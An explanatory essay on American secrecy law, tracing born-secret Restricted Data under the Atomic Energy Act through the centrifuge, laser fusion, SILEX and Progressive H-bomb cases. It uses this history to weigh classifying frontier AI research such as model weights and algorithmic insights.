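# Nuclear Restricted Data and the case for classifying frontier AI research

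## How American secrecy law works and what there is to keep secret in AI

Restricted Data is the category of American law that covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Unlike under any other kind of American government secrecy, the information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without an official having to decide anything. Some writers now propose similar treatment for breakthroughs in artificial intelligence (AI), especially the methods behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. That would be a large change, because the government normally has little power over people who never agreed to keep its secrets.

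### Ordinary classification

Most American government secrets are national security information, which becomes secret only when an authorised official classifies it. The current rules, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, are set out in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources, cryptology and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. The official must also conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. These rules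 still applied in August 2026, when the office's director, Michael Thomas, summarised them in its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". An official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified, and basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security cannot be classified. The official also sets a date for declassification, normally no more than ten years away and at most twenty-five, with exceptions for such things as the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, release can be slow. Thomas reported that more than 1,200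 cases were waiting before the panel that hears the final appeals, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

For AI, the condition about ownership and control matters most. If a company develops a new way to train models with its own staff and money, the order gives no official the power to classify the method, because it is not the American government's information. This is true even though a foreign government might find the method extremely useful. A government contractor who comes up with something that seems to need classification, however, must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

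Most people bound by these rules have accepted them in advance. To see classified information, a person must hold a security clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible), sign a nondisclosure agreement, and need the particular information for government work. The order's penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and they apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees. Some criminal statutes apply more widely, and one makes it a crime for anyone to publish classified information about American codes and ciphers. But a private citizen who has no clearance or contract and works from library books cannot violate the order just by having an idea.

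A private citizen can create Restricted Data by accident. Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of American classification, explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret as soon as it exists, without any official decision and even if the government does not own or control it. Officials can only decide afterwards to declassify it.

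### Stopping publication in advance

A newspaper that obtains a leaked document has not signed a nondisclosure agreement, and neither has a scientist who discovers something independently. To stop either from publishing, the government usually has to ask a court for a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, makes such an order very hard to get.

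The leading early case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In October 1927 the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet, attacked the city's police chief for keeping it off the newsstands, and the county attorney went to court to shut it down, according to Middle Tennessee State University's reference article on the case. A state law allowed judges to suppress any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. A publisher who wanted to start again had to satisfy the court about the character of the new paper or risk punishment for contempt. The U.S. Supreme Court called this the essence of censorship and struck the law down. Officials could still sue for libel after publication, but the state could not make publishers clear their accusations with a judge first, even if it let them try to prove the accusations true.

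One of the Court's exceptions has shaped the argument ever since. The Court said that no one would question the government's power in wartime to prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". Publishing a troopship's sailing date is different from reporting on a corrupt police chief, because an enemy submarine captain who reads the date needs no other information to attack, and a trial afterwards cannot bring back the soldiers who died.

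Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers four days later. In an unsigned opinion only a few paragraphs long, the Court held that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", that the government bears a heavy burden of justifying it, and that the government had not met that burden. The Court did not describe a case in which the government would succeed. Lawyers have to look for one in the separate opinions, where the justices disagree with one another.

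Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret. But he voted against the order because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. This phrase is the one usually quoted, and legal writers often treat it as the test, although it comes from a two-justice concurrence and not the Court's opinion. A harm that might well follow would not meet the test, nor would one that depends on a long chain of other people's decisions, one that lies years off, or one that the country could later repair.

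Justice William Brennan went further. The government had argued throughout that publication "could" or "might" prejudice the national interest, which Brennan considered surmise. Before a court issued even a temporary order, he wanted proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause harm comparable to "imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea". He accepted, for the sake of argument, that the exception might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have allowed an injunction against publishing the news in any circumstances.

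White's own opinion left the government more room. He stressed that Congress had not authorised this kind of order, and he rejected the government's request "at least in the absence of" an explicit and suitably limited law that did. On that reasoning, a government with such a law would have a stronger case than the one that lost in 1971. White also warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted after publication. He doubted that an order against these newspapers, or any others, would prevent much of the damage, because publication had already begun and many unauthorised people had the documents.

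### Chips, weights and insights

"AI" is too broad a word for deciding what to keep secret. A government might want to guard the computing power that runs a model, the finished model, or the knowledge of how to make one, and these differ greatly in how easily they can be leaked or stolen.

Computing power is the physical part, made up of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) lists chips and servers first among the layers of AI technology. Like a steel mill, a data centre is large and expensive, draws a lot of electricity, and is hard to copy quickly. A government can find out who has one by watching what goes in and out, and can delay a rival's by stopping a shipment of parts.

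Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a finished AI model. One large file holds the product of years of work and a great deal of money, and someone who steals it can run the model, given suitable chips, without knowing how to train one. Weights are easier to steal than industrial equipment because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by the security company Irregular on a study its chief executive wrote with RAND, an American research organisation, gives 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights. Still, the owner knows which machines hold the file, so it can keep those machines few and well guarded and watch for unusually large transfers.

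An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. It is like a baker's trick, such as chilling dough overnight to make a better loaf. Another baker can learn the whole trick from one sentence.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also examines how a company might protect such secrets. It found that insights are hard to keep in one place because they are spread across source code, documents, messages, and researchers' laptops and memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights can pass to an outsider in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Software that detects large file transfers will not catch a conversation at a conference, and an employee who moves to a competitor will still remember what they learned. A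 rival can also discover the same idea independently, without theft or a leak. Algorithmic insights and model weights overlap somewhat as categories of secret, because a thief who obtains a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to build it.

The study lists 44 routes by which an insight could leak. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the least capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people ever hold a complete insight, and they describe five levels of protection. The lower levels are largely good corporate practice. The top two, meant for highly capable state attackers, involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.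 Companies may be unable to do some of this without the government's help. The restrictions also hinder the research, because people who cannot talk freely about a technique have a harder time improving it.

At those upper levels a private laboratory would start to look like a classified one, but without the legal backing of a security clearance. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced technology, but it did not provide that legal backing. The help may include threat intelligence, assistance with vetting staff and better security for data centres, and a company can decline it.

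### Why know-how, and for what purpose

Chips are the obvious place to start for a government that wants to limit who can build powerful AI, because they are scarce and easy to count. But better algorithms gradually weaken controls on chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how improved methods have steadily reduced the computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A rule that applies only to the largest collections of chips then misses smaller ones that can do the same job, and a country cut off from the best chips can partly compensate with better know-how. So attention has moved to the know-how. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrain dangerous AI, compares chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires, and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

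People who want to keep such advances secret have two aims: to preserve a national lead over rivals, and to prevent dangerous systems that criminals or terrorists might misuse or that their own makers might lose control of. Mark and Scher give both as reasons for classifying AI research, but the two aims call for different rules. A government that wants to protect its lead has to keep a new technique from foreign laboratories, but only while it is ahead of what they have. Meanwhile, it wants American companies to use the technique quickly, and perhaps to share it among themselves. If the government thinks the technique itself is dangerous, it has to keep it from American companies too, and releasing it may never become safe. Secrecy will also achieve little if the people who already know the technique remain free to build with it. Mark and Scher therefore pair secrecy for research with a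 licensing system, under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

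## The Atomic Energy Act and its use on private research, 1946 to 1978

American physicists kept nuclear research secret before their government asked them to. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. Experiments over the next three months indicated that each split releases two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Physicists in several countries saw that such a chain reaction might make an enormously powerful bomb. Some of the most worried were European refugees working in the United States, who feared that Nazi Germany would build one first.

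Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to hold back their papers on fission. According to Quist, most American and British physicists were receptive, but Szilard's group could not reach a clear understanding with Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in France. Some Americans saw no need for secrecy, and the plan lapsed for that year. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940. The government's uranium committee had no interest in controlling information, and in April an admiral sitting in on one of its meetings told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. In June Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to read fission papers before journals printed them. It sent the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers, and the journals would print them later under their original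 dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

One of the withheld papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and the measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would serve very well. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. They used heavy water instead and never had enough of it for the key experiments. Quist suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Nobody can know that, but it is hard to imagine better conditions for secrecy. The secret was a single measurement that the other side had got wrong, and the few people who knew it all wanted to keep it. Yet the secrecy was noticeable from outside. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed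 that the leading American names had vanished from the journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb, according to a historian quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

### The 1946 Act

During the war, the army's Manhattan Project kept everything about the bomb secret, including its own existence. After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep in peacetime. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced on 20 December 1945 would have let scientists freely publish "basic scientific information". A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could have restricted only "related technical information", meaning the processes and techniques that put the science to use.

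During the hearings, senators found that line between science and technique hard to draw, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, also told the senators that the Espionage Act, the existing law against spying, did not forbid anyone to pass on militarily valuable information "discovered or developed by private persons". In April McMahon's committee replaced both categories with Restricted Data and changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The bill became law on 1 August 1946.

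The senators did not expect secrecy to work for long. In their report, they described America's atomic secrets as largely "secrets of nature", which other countries could and would discover, and warned that the protection of secrecy "grows weaker day by day". They wanted vigorous research to keep the country ahead in the meantime.

### What the definition covers

The current definition of Restricted Data, which dates from 1954, covers "all data concerning" three subjects, except data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

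The Act's definition of Restricted Data covers the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". It also covers the production of special nuclear material, the Act's name for plutonium and for uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. These materials make bombs and reactors possible, and the definition therefore includes methods of enriching uranium. The third subject is the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. This includes the design of civilian power stations, which have little to do with bombs except that reactors can make plutonium.

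The words "all data" set no limit on where the information came from, who owns it, or whether it is written down. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the committee reprinted, thought the word "concerning" made the definition even vaguer, because it covers anything related to the three subjects. The definition also covers pure theory, because the Act defines "design" to include research data, and research to include "theoretical analysis". Cheh argued that the definition could conceivably cover a college physics class or newspaper reports on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

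Her classroom example was realistic. In 1949 Enrico Fermi, who was teaching nuclear physics at the University of Chicago, told Congress that he would have liked to give his students some background on atomic energy. He had a fair idea of what was secret, but he avoided the subject because he feared a question that he would have to refuse to answer in front of the class.

The exception for declassified data allowed the Commission to release a whole field at once, so that later discoveries in that field were unrestricted from the start. In August 1948 it released mathematics, instrumentation, and all physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or elements above atomic number 90. Uranium is number 92 and plutonium number 94, so almost all work on reactors stayed restricted.

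### What changed in 1954

By 1953 the Soviet Union had the bomb and American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, urged Congress to let atomic data be "born free", except for weapons data and anything else the Commission had positive reasons to withhold.

Congress came close to abolishing born secrecy. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was drafting the new law, at one stage adopted language that required a decision by the Commission before information became Restricted Data. J. Lee Rankin, an assistant attorney general, objected that prosecutors in a spying trial would then have to prove that the information had been properly classified, and might have to show the court classification guides that were themselves secret. The committee went back to the 1946 rule. It also dropped a proposal under which secrecy would have lapsed after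 three years unless the Commission renewed it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies take part in every branch of atomic energy except weapons, but it kept the basic rule on information. Congress changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly, chiefly by adding weapon "design". It changed the test for declassification more. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". The 1954 Act allows release if publication poses no "undue risk". Quist explains that the old test was severe, while the new one lets officials use judgment and accept some risk. Congress also told the Commission to review its secrets continuously, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for releasing them.

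### How officials run the system

Congress abolished the Commission in the mid-1970s, and the Department of Energy has held its powers over Restricted Data since 1977. The "undue risk" test for declassification remains in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security applies it. Once a topic is declassified, junior officials review the documents that deal with it, using classification guides that list what is still secret and at what level. Outsiders cannot always consult these guides. When Cheh asked the department for a list of declassified topics in 1979, the only one available was more than six years old, and officials admitted it was obsolete.

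Between 1944 and 1946 the government filed 25 patent applications for Manhattan Project inventions and kept them in sealed packages. When the Department of Energy reviewed them in 1979, it judged that all 25 still contained Restricted Data.

Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, told the House committee in 1980 that he doubted officials could make declassified information secret again. But Quist notes that regulations issued in 1998 let officials treat new information in an already opened field as Restricted Data if it has not spread widely.

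**Formerly Restricted Data** is still secret, despite its name. The 1954 Act allows the energy and defence authorities to jointly move information out of Restricted Data if it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons and they can protect it as ordinary defence information. Soldiers can then see it with their normal military clearances instead of the special ones that Restricted Data requires. The government still may not give it to another country without a formal agreement.

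**Access permits.** Companies needed to know how reactors worked to build them. In April 1955 the Commission began issuing permits to any business that could show a possible use for Restricted Data on civilian atomic energy. The company's staff had to pass security investigations and follow the Commission's rules for guarding the information. The lower "L" clearance was enough for material marked Confidential, while the full "Q" clearance gave access to everything else.

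The criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data depend on what the speaker intends or has reason to believe. As the law stood in 1980, a person who disclosed it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to life imprisonment. The original 1954 law allowed a death sentence if the jury recommended it. A person who only had reason to believe that the data would be used in one of those ways faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A separate offence, with a fine of up to $2,500, covers present and former government employees, contractors and licensees who knowingly disclose the data to someone not authorised to receive it, whatever their motive.

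The "reason to believe" standard may be easy to meet. In 1941 the Supreme Court considered nearly identical words in the Espionage Act and held that information can benefit a foreign nation without harming the United States. A scientist who publishes a discovery for everyone's benefit presumably knows that foreigners read journals. However, according to Representative Paul McCloskey, a former prosecutor who attended the hearings, Justice Department and FBI officials indicated in 1980 that they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Atomic Energy Act.

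If the Energy Department believes that someone is about to violate the Atomic Energy Act, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to prevent it. In the Pentagon Papers dispute, Justice White had found that the government had no such law to support its case. The government relied on the Act's provision when it obtained an injunction against a magazine in 1979.

### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

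Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, studied this question for the House committee in May 1980. He showed that the Commission had relied on born secrecy throughout its existence, even for an idea "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". He found that Congress in 1946 plainly preferred tight control to open science, but he recounts no debate or vote in which Congress decided to cover private ideas. In his account, born secrecy grew out of wartime practice. Everything about the bomb was already secret, the Act kept it that way, and the Commission then adopted the rule as a working assumption without using the words "born classified".

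In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant the Act to cover work outside government projects. But he admitted that applying it to private activities was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested removing the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to the Act. The Commission passed the letter to Congress, but Congress took no action.

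Respectable evidence supports the broad reading. James Newman, who was counsel to McMahon's committee, and Byron Miller, who helped draft the bill, wrote in a 1948 book that the ban applied equally to data from a government laboratory and to "the private research of an individual scientist". The Act also has provisions on Restricted Data from other countries' programmes and in private patent applications. These provisions make little sense if only the American government can produce Restricted Data.

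Cheh nevertheless favoured the narrow reading. Much of the Act concerns who may gain "access" to Restricted Data, which suggests that the government holds all of it, and people don't need the government's permission to access their own thoughts. In 1954, over the Commission's objections, Congress also barred it from restricting information except where a law gave it the power. She pointed out that Newman and Miller's opinion does not show that the rest of Congress agreed. Her main legal argument was that courts should not find a power of doubtful constitutionality in an ambiguous law, so Congress has to be clear if it wants to control what private people may say.

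The committee was still waiting for court papers from the 1979 magazine case, and it put off its conclusions on Restricted Data to a later report. It complained that the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act formed a "patchwork" through which the department could claim almost any intellectual property it came across. McCloskey, who added his own views, wanted Congress to change the law. His bill would have exempted lawfully published information and anything derived from it, and would have punished private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help another country.

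The wording of the Act supports the government's position, because "all data" has no exception for private work. The Act's history gives that position much less support, since Congress had several chances to say that it meant to include private ideas and never did.

### A worked example

Suppose a physicist who has never held a security clearance works for a company with no government contract. Using university textbooks and published papers on lasers, she works out how to enrich uranium in a much smaller plant than the usual methods need.

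On the government's reading, her method became Restricted Data when she worked it out, because it concerns the production of special nuclear material. Her use of public textbooks does not change this if the combination is new. In 1978 a senator asked Donald Kerr, an Energy Department official, what rights an author would keep in a work that drew on public sources but turned out to be Restricted Data. Kerr answered that the author would have no right to publish it. Her method would not be restricted if the department had already declassified that part of enrichment research, but she might struggle to find out whether it had.

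The Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* currently allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These requirements are in tension with the Act, which makes such information secret without any official decision. In practice the government would probably not act against a researcher until the Secretary had signed, but she would be unwise to treat that as permission to publish.

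If the full security rules apply, the physicist may tell only people with a clearance and a need to know about her method, which probably rules out her manager and the company's patent lawyer. Cheh thought that the security rules did not apply to people with no connection to the government. On that view, the physicist could discuss the method with her colleagues in the ordinary course of business, provided she had no reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or to help another country. She can probably keep her notes, since Energy Department officials testified in 1980 that the Act did not forbid mere possession. Quist, however, thinks that someone could create Restricted Data and then lose the right to possess it.

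The Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing special nuclear material to apply for a patent or send the government a full description. In 1980 the deadline was six months. If the inventor applies for a patent, the patent office must show the application to the Energy Department, which can ask for a secrecy order forbidding the inventor to disclose its contents. In 1980 the department had 76 such orders in force on privately owned applications. Orders on private applications lasted eleven years on average.

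She risks life in prison if she sells the method to a foreign government in order to help it, and ten years if she publishes it in a journal and prosecutors can prove she had reason to believe another country would benefit. Cheh pointed out that once officials warn her that publication would help a foreign nation, they can say the warning gave her reason to believe it. Asking the government whether her idea is secret could therefore weaken her legal position.

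The department can declassify the method, or the field it belongs to, under the "undue risk" test. Publication abroad would not declassify it automatically, but it would help her case. In 1953 the Commission's director of classification told Congress it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other nations had already published. After declassification the department can lift the secrecy order and she can receive her patent, since the Act permits patents on enrichment methods. She can also claim compensation for the delay, but is unlikely to receive much. By 1980 the board that hears such claims had considered only two that involved secrecy orders. It rejected one, and the inventor in the other settled for $120,000 and gave up all rights.

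### *Scientific American*, 1950

Early in 1950, *Scientific American* was preparing to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a leading physicist who advised the Commission. The editors did not submit it for review, because they considered its technical content well known to physicists around the world. But Bethe had sent copies to colleagues, including a member of the Commission.

In March, with the April issue already printing, the Commission asked the magazine to remove parts of the article. The editors reluctantly cut several sentences, and the Commission supervised the destruction of the type, the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. The dispute never went to court.

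In telegrams to its managers, the Commission asked staff and consultants to stop publicly discussing the thermonuclear reactions relevant to the new bomb, even where the information was unclassified, because people might guess from the speaker's job which ideas the government was pursuing. This concern applied to insiders such as Bethe, who had access to government secrets. The episode therefore shows less about the treatment of private research than the destroyed magazines might suggest.

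### The centrifuge companies

The first serious conflict with private research concerned uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving a higher share of uranium-235 near the centre. In 1960 several American companies asked to start work on centrifuges. The Commission feared that centrifuges would make bomb material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide. But it could not simply refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and a ban would have handicapped American firms in a market that the government wanted them to win.

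The Commission's solution was the access permit, under which companies would give it their technical data, license their inventions to the government for a royalty, and follow its security rules. Commission staff immediately saw that a company that did not want the government's secrets would not need a permit. The new rule, which took effect on 20 April 1961, therefore applied whether or not a company wanted access to government data, so companies in effect needed the Commission's permission to see their own work.

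By 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff wanted a firmer legal basis for restricting private information, and they began to draft a regulation, Part 26, on what they called Private Restricted Data. The 1964 draft stated openly for the first time that the Act covered information from anyone, including people who had never worked on government atomic projects. Anyone sharing such information would need a permit. The staff considered a complete ban on sharing private centrifuge data but rejected it because it would have raised the question of whether the government was taking people's property without compensation too sharply.

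The Justice Department had doubts, and in 1965 one of its lawyers, Wayne Barrett, argued that controlling private information was so drastic a step that Congress would have mentioned it explicitly. He found that the sections the Commission relied on stated a general policy, dealt with contractors and licensees, or punished something close to treason. Franklin Parks, the Commission's expert on the subject, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but answered that Barrett had ignored the fears of 1946 and that the Act had to be read as a whole. In 1966 the department agreed to let the rule go ahead if the Commission removed the references to criminal penalties.

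The draft drew new objections when it was published in 1967. The New York City Bar Association called the definition of Restricted Data "fragile support" for such a large restriction on private people, and thought the rule unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union called it a prior restraint. Commission lawyers tried narrower definitions to meet the charge of vagueness, but colleagues complained that these could leave some secrets unprotected. The commissioners were still unconvinced in January 1969 and sent the legal questions out for another study, and Part 26 never took effect.

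Meanwhile the Commission got the companies to stop their centrifuge work by other means. Its own contractors had moved well ahead of private industry, and it no longer saw much reason to let the private work continue. Four firms that had started with access permits were by then working under "no-funds" contracts, which paid them nothing but bound them to the government's security rules. According to press reports in March 1967, the government decided that stopping private centrifuge work would best serve national security. All four companies complied. Cheh notes that this was catastrophic for one of them because centrifuges were its entire business.

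The companies gave up their research, and no court ever decided whether the government could have forced them to. They had little reason to fight, because a firm that hopes to sell nuclear technology needs licences and goodwill from the agency it would have to sue.

### KMS and laser fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, told the Commission about its work on fusion power. It planned to heat tiny fuel pellets with short, powerful laser pulses until the atoms in the fuel fused. Hydrogen bombs also release energy by fusion, so the research might have helped someone design a weapon. Once again a private company was producing information that the Commission regarded as born secret.

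Part 26 would have covered the case, but it had just been shelved, so the Commission went back to contracts that carried no government money. Its own general counsel had criticised that method two years earlier: "Control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing." The method's great advantage was that a company that signed a contract had agreed to the security rules, so the Commission no longer had to show that the Act imposed them.

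Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Fusion, the company's fusion business, also had trouble with the patent rules. He applied for a patent on fuel pellets on 13 July 1970. That October the government placed the application under a secrecy order, which it lifted in October 1974 after declassifying the contents. The patent office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. Brueckner appealed with the Energy Department's support, and on 26 June 1980 a federal appeals court ruled for him because the Act bars patents only on inventions "useful solely" in weapons, and his pellets had a peaceful use. The application had taken ten years, including four under the secrecy order and most of the rest in the dispute over patentability.

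### SILEX

The Energy Department wrote rules for private Restricted Data in 1998, about thirty years after the Commission abandoned Part 26. The department first used the rules on SILEX, a process that separates isotopes with lasers. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data.

Unlike in the centrifuge cases, a senior official has to sign the decision, so a company knows who is responsible and no longer has to infer from a permit rule or a negotiated contract that the government considers its work secret. Other researchers learn less, because the public notice does not have to give any details. A physicist working separately on laser enrichment could read it and still not know which of her ideas it covers.

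## The Progressive magazine's hydrogen bomb article, 1979

*The Progressive*, a left-wing political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, had no nuclear licences or contracts to lose, unlike the centrifuge companies. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to report on the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Day and Morland hoped that people who understood the weapons would debate them more critically, and that this would help bring about disarmament.

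Morland had never held a security clearance. He had a degree in economics and had taken five courses in physics and chemistry. He spent about six months studying public sources and, with the Energy Department's permission, visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees. He usually told people who he was and what he was writing. Someone may have told him more than they should have, but the government did not argue in court that he had seen or stolen classified material. His article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", described how a hydrogen bomb works.

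### From draft to injunction

Day sent drafts to several reviewers, and one of them passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens telephoned the magazine to urge it not to publish. When the editors dismissed the idea, he sent the draft to the Energy Department. The magazine then sent its own copy, which arrived on 27 February 1979. According to Judge Robert Warren's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Day wrote in his covering letter that the article contained technical information on weapon design, and he asked officials to check its accuracy.

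Two senior officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel told Day and Knoll by telephone that publication would injure the United States and help other nations. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defence programmes, met the magazine's staff. He said the department objected only to the secret portions, and he offered to help rewrite them so that the article could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would print the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

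The government sued the next day. The federal judge in Madison was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside, so the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure meant to last until a fuller hearing. He said he would have to think hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

Both sides gave their evidence in affidavits, or sworn written statements, and Warren read the most sensitive ones in private. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read them too. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign nondisclosure agreements, so their own lawyers could not tell them what the secret evidence contained. Warren rejected a suggestion to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He also held no hearing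 at which lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses.

When the parties returned on 26 March, Warren offered them a last chance to settle through mediation. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed this, warning him that the case could damage both press freedom and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five mediators with security clearances (two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge as chair) would have ten days to seek agreement on cuts. The magazine's lawyer replied that the editors would not negotiate over their First Amendment rights, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction barring the magazine from publishing the Restricted Data in the article until the case was over. As far as he knew, no American court had ever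 restrained a publication in this way.

### Did the Act forbid publishing?

The government's main argument went from the Atomic Energy Act to the injunction in four steps:

1. The article contained data concerning the design of atomic weapons, which is Restricted Data unless officials have declassified it.
2. The Act makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data to anyone, with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.
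3. A magazine that prints the data communicates it to its readers.
4. When someone is about to commit this crime, the Attorney General may ask a court to prevent it.

On this view, it did not matter that Morland had worked out some of the material himself. In a footnote to their brief, the government's lawyers said that Congress had wanted such information "classified at birth" so that nobody could spread it before officials had assessed it.

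This statute gave the government a great advantage it had lacked in the Pentagon Papers case, where Justice White had stressed that no law authorised the order. The magazine's lawyers replied that White had asked for an "express" and "appropriately limited" law, and that this one was neither. It mentioned communicating, transmitting and disclosing, but not publishing.

Neither side could find much legal authority. The House Government Operations Committee, which reviewed the dispute in 1980, noted that the only earlier reported cases under this section had involved espionage. Two legal scholars, Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, had searched the Act's long legislative history in 1973 and found nothing on whether publishing counted. But they concluded that the same word in the Espionage Act should cover publishing, because the ban could hardly work otherwise. Ordinary English also supports the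 government's reading, since a person who prints a fact has surely disclosed it. Warren held in one sentence that the words "include publishing in a magazine".

The magazine also argued that the definition of Restricted Data was overbroad, meaning that it forbade a good deal of speech that the Constitution protects, and vague, meaning that people could not tell what it forbade. Its lawyers said Congress had chosen "the most drastic means" available by restricting everything on the subject, whatever its origin and however easy it was to find, until officials released it. They also said writers had no fair warning, because writers could not know what officials had released.

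Warren found the law neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case". Limiting the ruling this way made his task much easier, because an account of how a hydrogen bomb works falls squarely within the law's definition, and officials had personally told the editors that the law covered it. He did not have to consider a physics teacher or a reporter writing about a power station. He also did not discuss the born-secret rule by name, although the committee thought he had arguably accepted it implicitly.

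### Was the secret already public?

The defendants' main factual claim was that no secret was left to protect, because any diligent person could find the information and other nations either had it or could get it. If so, the editors could not have had reason to believe that printing it would injure the United States. Their lawyers cited the wartime case of a man named Heine, who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled them from magazines, trade catalogues, correspondence with manufacturers and conversations at the New York World's Fair. Judge Learned Hand had ruled that the Espionage Act did not apply to material that anyone could lawfully collect.

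Theodore Postol, of the government's Argonne National Laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopaedia entry by Edward Teller, a leading designer of the bomb. Postol also drew on Hans Bethe's 1950 *Scientific American* article, which the Atomic Energy Commission had censored. Bethe gave evidence for the government, swearing that the published literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's article and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them. The magazine had no witness with direct knowledge of weapon design until Ray Kidder, a designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, came forward to dispute the government's claims.

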